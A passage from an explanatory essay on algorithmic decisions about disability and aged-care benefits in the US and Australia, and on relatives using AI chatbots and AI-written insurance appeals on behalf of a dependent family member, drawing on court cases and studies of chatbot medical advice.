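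In *Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues found a similar need for helpers among people seeking land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People on the margins of public services often relied on lawyers or non-profit staff to follow up applications and contest refusals. The researchers compare this open-ended work to "accompaniment", a term from global health for staying with a patient through a long course of treatment. They want public services to take on more of the burden by preventing wrong refusals and making them easier to contest.

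In the Idaho case, a court order restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. In a later settlement, reached in 2016, the state agreed to develop a new system. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that anyone may help with an appeal and that the state will pay trained representatives to do so. Until the new system is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011.

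But the lawsuit did not quickly produce an accurate tool. The state chose another assessment, whose publisher wanted to keep the manual secret. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that a judge told the state to either disclose the manual to people who requested it for an appeal or find another supplier. The Lawfare article *Challenging the Machine* recommends requiring such disclosure in contracts from the start, so that suppliers cannot use trade secrets to block challenges. In 2024 the court appointed a "special master" to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and in September 2025 the state was still choosing a new tool.

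### Arkansas's hours of care

In December 2015 Arkansas wrote to elderly and disabled people on its home-care programme to say that the programme's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The letter did not mention that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgement in deciding how many hours of help each person got. According to the state supreme court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), the algorithm used a 286-question assessment to put each person into one of 23 groups. The groups received between 6 and 81 hours a week, and nurses could not move anyone to a different group. By May 2016, according to the plaintiffs, 47 per cent of people had lost hours and 43 per cent had gained them.

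Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia, had her care cut from 46 hours to 35. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. She could hardly have challenged the algorithm herself, but Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court for her and Ledgerwood. The judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016).

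The litigation also exposed errors in the software. During the federal case, the state admitted that it had used the wrong calculation for Jacobs. The Markup reports that the company running the tool had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Ordinary appeals had not uncovered this. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, has said that at one point only nine of 196 people who appealed had won. Reviewers may be unable to see an error, so a low success rate for appeals doesn't prove that a system is accurate.

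Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court. His hours had fallen from 56 to 32, and those of another plaintiff, Louella Jones, from 40 to 19. Jones had no family or friends nearby, and testified that she went without food because she could not prepare it. In November 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a judge then banned the algorithm because the state had not properly announced it to the public.

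Relatives also helped outside court. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes workshops for disabled people and their families, and videos of clients' lives that reached at least 30,000 people. The lawyers say press coverage made the state fix errors in the algorithm. None of this required legal authority, but a family that publishes a video of someone's care should have that person's agreement.

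The ruling concerned public notice rather than accuracy, so the state could adopt another system. The replacement classed about 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to change its procedures and to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit, brought by three disabled people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023).

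### New disputes in Nebraska and Australia

Angela Bessey is the guardian of her brother Nicholas, who has developmental disabilities and lives in Nebraska. The state cut his funding by 35 per cent after assessing him with a tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas algorithm, though his condition had not improved. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a lawsuit on his behalf, which alleges that the state relied on secret criteria and did not explain the cut. As his guardian, she can act for him, but she can do little with that authority if the notice contains nothing she can dispute.

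Families face a different obstacle in Australia, where an algorithm has decided since November 2025 how much government funding older people get for care at home. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A human assessor interviews the person and enters the answers but cannot change the result, even if it seems clinically wrong.

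SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the health department had managed the system unreasonably. The ombudsman recommended changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, so it does not show how many people received too little.

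According to figures the Aged Care Guide published in July, the department upheld 92 decisions on review and changed or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those it ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 failed for lack of legal standing. The figures do not include reasons for the withdrawals or the lack of standing. If some of the 102 requests came from relatives without the right form, the department could have told them how to get authority before rejecting their requests.

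The government expects a new review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It has also promised an independent review of the assessments in the first half of the year. An opposition bill would go further by letting assessors depart from the algorithm, requiring notices to explain how the tool was used, and giving people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment (HelloCare, 2026). *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called in November for a human override.

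Australia's disability insurance scheme may be heading for a similar dispute. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* reports that in 2021 the government abandoned a plan to base each disabled person's budget on one of 400 "personas", after disability groups objected that these could not reflect individual needs. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is now moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment. Families will need to know whether anyone they can speak to has the power to change that budget.

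## When a relative acts on AI advice for someone else

The daughter needs no legal authority to ask a chatbot about her mother's medicines or to act on the answer. If she brings ibuprofen to the ward and says "I checked, it's fine", her mother may assume that she asked a pharmacist. Her mother may never see the advice the chatbot gave her daughter, and for her it is closer to a decision that someone else has already made.

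Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* reports that, after asking a chatbot about health, 40 per cent of people surveyed consulted a professional and 35 per cent talked to family or friends, but some advised another person or adjusted medication. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that one in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else. They warn that the information people type on a dependant's behalf may be less accurate or complete.

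### How an error passes through the family

Suppose the mother's leg aches and her daughter asks a chatbot about it on her behalf. The table shows how the question reaches the chatbot and how the answer returns to the mother, with one possible error at each step.

| Link | What could go wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| What the mother feels | She is passing less urine, a possible sign of kidney trouble, but thinks nothing of it | A nurse asks about specific symptoms |
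| What she tells her daughter | She mentions the ache, but not the ibuprofen a visitor gave her that morning | The daughter asks what she has already taken |
| What the daughter types | She leaves out the weak kidneys and four other medicines | She copies from a list of conditions and medicines, and her mother reads the question |
| What the chatbot answers | It says the combination is usually fine, without asking about kidneys | A pharmacist, or the official medicines leaflet |
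| What the daughter understands | She remembers "usually fine" and forgets the warning below it | She reads the whole answer aloud to her mother |
| What the daughter does | She hands over the tablets without telling the ward | Staff check the tablets against her mother's chart first |

Small risks add up along a chain like this. If each of the six links worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Real links are not independent, and a later one can correct an error made at an earlier one. A pharmacist who hears only "ibuprofen and lisinopril" may well ask about kidney disease. But a pharmacist who speaks only to the daughter cannot find out about the visitor's tablets, which the daughter doesn't know about. If her mother joined by phone, the pharmacist could check most of the chain at once.

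A relative can also improve the information. The daughter may remember a diagnosis that her mother has forgotten, or notice that her mother is more confused than usual.

### The February 2026 trial

The best evidence about the middle of this chain comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what care was needed. For each of the ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group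 used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent. People without chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as chatbot users, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

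The transcripts help show where the 60-point gap in naming conditions arose. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations. Roughly 26 points were therefore lost by the time the model answered, because the user left something out or the model misread the question. The other 34 or so were lost afterwards, when people did not include a correct suggestion in their own answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39 per cent were right, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

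Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users said they trusted the model because of impressions such as "the AI seemed pretty confident." Another user was cleverer, holding back a fact and later using it to test the model's suggestion.

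In two chatbot conversations, people described the same life-threatening bleed around the brain in very similar words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), and was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Nobody knows exactly why the answers differed so much. A daughter describing her mother's symptoms could easily change the first phrase to the second without noticing, so she should type her mother's own words. If the headache is sudden and severe, she should call an ambulance instead of asking a chatbot.

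The trial did not test what happens when a relative asks for the patient. After small pilot studies, the researchers changed the scenarios from the third person to the second ("You have a persistent headache"), so each participant played the patient. Participants also had every symptom in writing, while the daughter knows only the symptoms her mother mentions. The trial leaves out the first two links in the table and the last one, so a real family could do worse than the participants did.

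### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The trial took place in autumn 2024, and the models it tested are now old. OpenAI said it had retired the version tested and that its current models answer health questions significantly better, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. But a GP who co-authored the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

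The newer evidence is mixed. KIOS describes a study in which chatbots treated 52 per cent of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people really use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports the general point that the style of a test matters. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same cases in two styles. The models judged urgency correctly 63.6 per cent of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1 per cent when the question read like a patient's message.

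These tests measure how well models handle cases that researchers have written out in full. No members of the public took part, so the tests cannot show whether the gap between a model alone and a person using it has closed. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

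A daughter asking an AI for advice about her parent may forget to mention the parent's weak kidneys. The model might help by asking about them, but better medical knowledge alone won't make up for the omission. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests usually skip the stage where a doctor questions a patient to get the facts. It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly when information is missing, and writes a summary a clinician can use. A trial with relatives as go-betweens could measure the same things.

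### What studies of carers have measured

Two 2026 studies asked people to rate chatbot answers to carers' questions. Neither tested whether carers can spot a wrong one.

Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 Americans caring for children for *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*. Each caregiver read six GPT-4o answers to questions about common childhood infections and rated them on overall satisfaction and eight qualities, including "accuracy", which meant how correct the answer seemed. The researchers deliberately dropped qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as how harmful an answer might be.

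Before seeing any answers, more than 80 per cent of the carers rated accuracy and credibility as highly important. When they later rated answers, however, their satisfaction was more strongly associated with usefulness, which included things like suggesting what to do next. A one-point rise in an answer's usefulness rating went with 2.53 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, compared with 1.81 times for perceived accuracy and 1.52 times for credibility. This doesn't prove that carers would prefer a practical but wrong answer to a correct but vague one, because they were never given that choice. It does suggest that satisfaction is a poor sign of safety, since a very practical answer such as "Usually fine for a few days, take it with food" would be dangerous for the mother.

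In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT-4o with a version given extra instructions about dementia care. Twelve people rated the answers to 32 typical questions. Ten were health or social care professionals and only two were listed as informal carers, so the results are limited evidence of what carers themselves would notice. The ratings showed no significant difference between the versions in accuracy, bias or potential harm, but the raters found the enhanced version's answers more relevant and practical.

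Zhou and colleagues also report greater satisfaction with the enhanced version, but the average scores they give are lower for that version (4.58 out of 7) than for ordinary ChatGPT (5.44), so this finding is best set aside. The interviews are more useful. One rater noticed that an answer assumed the relative already had dementia, and others complained that the answers rarely told carers to contact a social worker or the patient's own doctor. Both comments concern missing information, which a satisfied carer might not notice.

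*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) has the same limitation. Its participants talked to a chatbot about subjects they chose, then filled in a questionnaire. The application did not store the conversations, so the researchers could not check whether the advice was right. A better test would put a known error into half the answers and record how many carers notice it and how many would act on it.

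### AI-written insurance appeals

Relatives can also use AI to challenge a decision about someone else. Several services now write appeals against insurers' refusals, including Fight Health Insurance, Claimable and Counterforce Health. Quartz explains that Fight Health Insurance users upload the refusal, and the software identifies the treatment and the insurer's reason for refusing it. Users then confirm or correct these details, add any medical records, and choose between several draft letters. Claimable (2026) says its letters combine the patient's own account with clinical studies, laws and the insurer's policies.

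Claimable reports success rates above 80 per cent for established conditions and says insurers reverse refusals in under ten days on average. It also sells its service to drug manufacturers, which gain when insurers pay for their products. Counterforce's co-founder told CBS News (*Philadelphia area woman believes AI helped her fight health insurance denial*) that the company had trained its system on tens of thousands of successful appeals, and that the system does eight to ten hours of research in less than two minutes. The founder of Fight Health Insurance says many patients have used it successfully.

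There is much less independent evidence, and most of it consists of single cases. The patient in the CBS News report, Joani Reisen, lost two appeals over a drug for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, then won a third after sending an 11-page letter written by Counterforce's software. Her insurer says AI had no influence and that the outcome changed because a second outside doctor found a diagnosis in her records that the first had overlooked. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Donald Grant, who won approval for spinal surgery with an appeal that Claimable helped to write. In the letter, he demanded that no algorithm play any part in the decision. But he also emailed it to the insurer's chief executive, public officials and reporters, so it is impossible to tell how much the wording mattered.

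Claimable's 80 per cent success rate also means little unless we know how often similar patients win on their own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), patients won about half their appeals against five large insurers in 2025. Claimable's rate is well above that, but it is about the same as the rate in KFF's Medicare Advantage figures.

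Some appeals succeed for reasons unrelated to persuasive writing. *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that about 60 per cent of the appeals won by one Illinois medical practice concerned missing records and other administrative problems. A fair test of AI-written letters would randomly offer some patients a letter and others a simple template with a list of documents to attach. Even if the letters were no more persuasive than the template, AI letter services could still help by encouraging people to appeal when they would otherwise have given up.

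Invented citations are the most obvious danger. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 produced on neurological intensive care. Of these, 28.3 per cent did not exist, and 55 per cent had at least one inaccuracy. The models were not writing appeals, and a service that draws on a fixed library of real studies should do better. Even a real study can be irrelevant, for example if it followed patients in their fifties.

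If the daughter uses one of these services to appeal against the 17 days, she should open every source and delete any that she cannot find or that doesn't support the sentence citing it. An insurer that finds one invented study has a reason to distrust the rest of the letter. Her mother should check the facts about herself, since the appeal is hers. A letter that says she "cannot climb stairs", when she can manage them slowly with help, would contradict her therapist's notes, which will probably help her more than ten pages of citations.

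### What the mother needs in order to question her daughter

Someone who relies on a relative's use of AI needs some of the same things as someone challenging an insurer. The mother needs to know that AI was involved, to have grounds for doubting its answer, and to have a way to get the answer checked before it affects her. Four steps would meet most of these needs.

The daughter should first tell her mother where the advice came from. "ChatGPT says you can take these together" is enough, and is much better than "I checked". It lets her mother decide how far to trust the answer. It also stops the ward doctor from later hearing that "somebody said it was fine" and assuming that a pharmacist had said so.

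Her mother should also be able to see the question and the full answer, or hear her daughter read both aloud if she can't read a phone screen. The question is often more revealing, because she can notice that her daughter never mentioned her kidneys without knowing anything about drug interactions. It is better to show her the question before sending it, so she can object to sharing the information at all. In Pew Research Center's survey, 26 per cent of people who use chatbots for health were uncomfortable giving them their own personal health information, and a mother might mind more when someone else types it in.

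The mother then needs a chance to correct the facts. She may say that she has already taken ibuprofen today, or that the packet in the photograph is an old one. Asking "Is there anything here that's wrong or missing?" is more likely to prompt such corrections than "Is that all right?" The daughter should then ask the chatbot again with the corrected facts.

The last step is to check with a professional before doing anything that is hard to undo, such as starting or stopping a medicine, changing a dose, cancelling an appointment, or staying at home with symptoms that could be an emergency. But if the chatbot suggests raising her mother's leg on a pillow, her mother can try it without that check and stop if it hurts.

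Professionals can be misled too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors used a language model to answer questions about skin conditions. On some questions the model's answer or its sources were wrong, and the invitation did not warn the doctors of this. As the title indicates, the model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have. A pharmacist who only pastes the daughter's question into another chatbot has not checked the advice independently.

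Clinicians may also be hard to reach at the time of day when the question comes up. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional health increase in the evening and at night. The mother is on a ward, so a nurse can help at any hour. A relative at home may have to call an out-of-hours service, or leave the tablets until morning if the pain is bearable.

The mother may reasonably prefer to let her daughter deal with the phone and tell her only if anything changes. Her daughter then doesn't have to show her every conversation, but she should not treat permission to look things up as permission to change her mother's medicines. If her mother cannot follow the explanation, the daughter should involve whoever has authority to decide for her mother before any change.

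### Who is responsible if the advice causes harm

If the mother takes the ibuprofen and her kidneys get worse, several people might have prevented it. Her daughter didn't tell the chatbot about her kidney problems, and the company released a chatbot that answered without asking about them. The visitor gave her the tablets without telling the ward, and the staff may not have warned the family against bringing in medicines. The mother chose to take the tablets, but she believed somebody had checked.

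It seems fairest to hold each of them responsible for what they knew and could control. The daughter knew about her mother's kidneys but may not have known they mattered. Andrew Bean, who led the trial, told KIOS that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". The company is better placed to know which facts change an answer about common painkillers, and it can design its chatbot to ask for them, so it seems wrong to blame the user for every omission. The daughter is more responsible if the chatbot did ask and she ignored the question, or if she let her mother think the advice came from a pharmacist.

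Legal responsibility is harder to divide. Courts generally expect an unpaid relative to take reasonable care, not to have a pharmacist's knowledge, although the rules differ between countries and may be stricter for someone who has formally taken charge of a person's care. A claim against the company faces the same obstacles as any claim over a chatbot's wrong answer, including courts' reluctance to treat bad information as a defective product. The company may also argue that the daughter's omission, or her decision to hand over the tablets, caused the injury. A family that kept the question and answer can at least show what the chatbot was told and how it replied.

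### Whether this asks too much of carers

Many carers are already exhausted when they open a chatbot, and at midnight they may have no other source of advice. Requiring them to document, discuss and verify every answer would add to their unpaid work, and those with the least time would find the rule hardest to follow. Some might go back to guessing. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, tells KIOS that a chatbot's advice is substantially better than nothing when care is hard to afford or reach.

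The objection is also personal. Families have long passed on advice from neighbours, magazines and half-remembered leaflets without formally checking it. A daughter who has looked after her mother for years may feel insulted by the suggestion that she now needs a procedure to do the same.

Both complaints are good reasons to keep the steps small. Telling her mother that the advice came from a chatbot takes a few seconds, and reading her the question takes perhaps a minute. Only the professional check takes much effort, and it applies only when a mistake would be hard to reverse. That check would be just as sensible for advice from a neighbour, although a neighbour would probably sound less sure and be less likely to give a neat answer that seems to be about this particular patient.

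Organisations could also take on much of this work, since they are better able to do it. A chatbot could ask whether the question is about someone else, request the person's conditions and medicines before answering, and write a short summary for the daughter to show her mother or read to a pharmacist. The hospital could give the family an up-to-date medicines list with "weak kidneys: no ibuprofen" printed at the top, which would protect the mother even if her daughter asked a neighbour instead of a chatbot, or asked no one.
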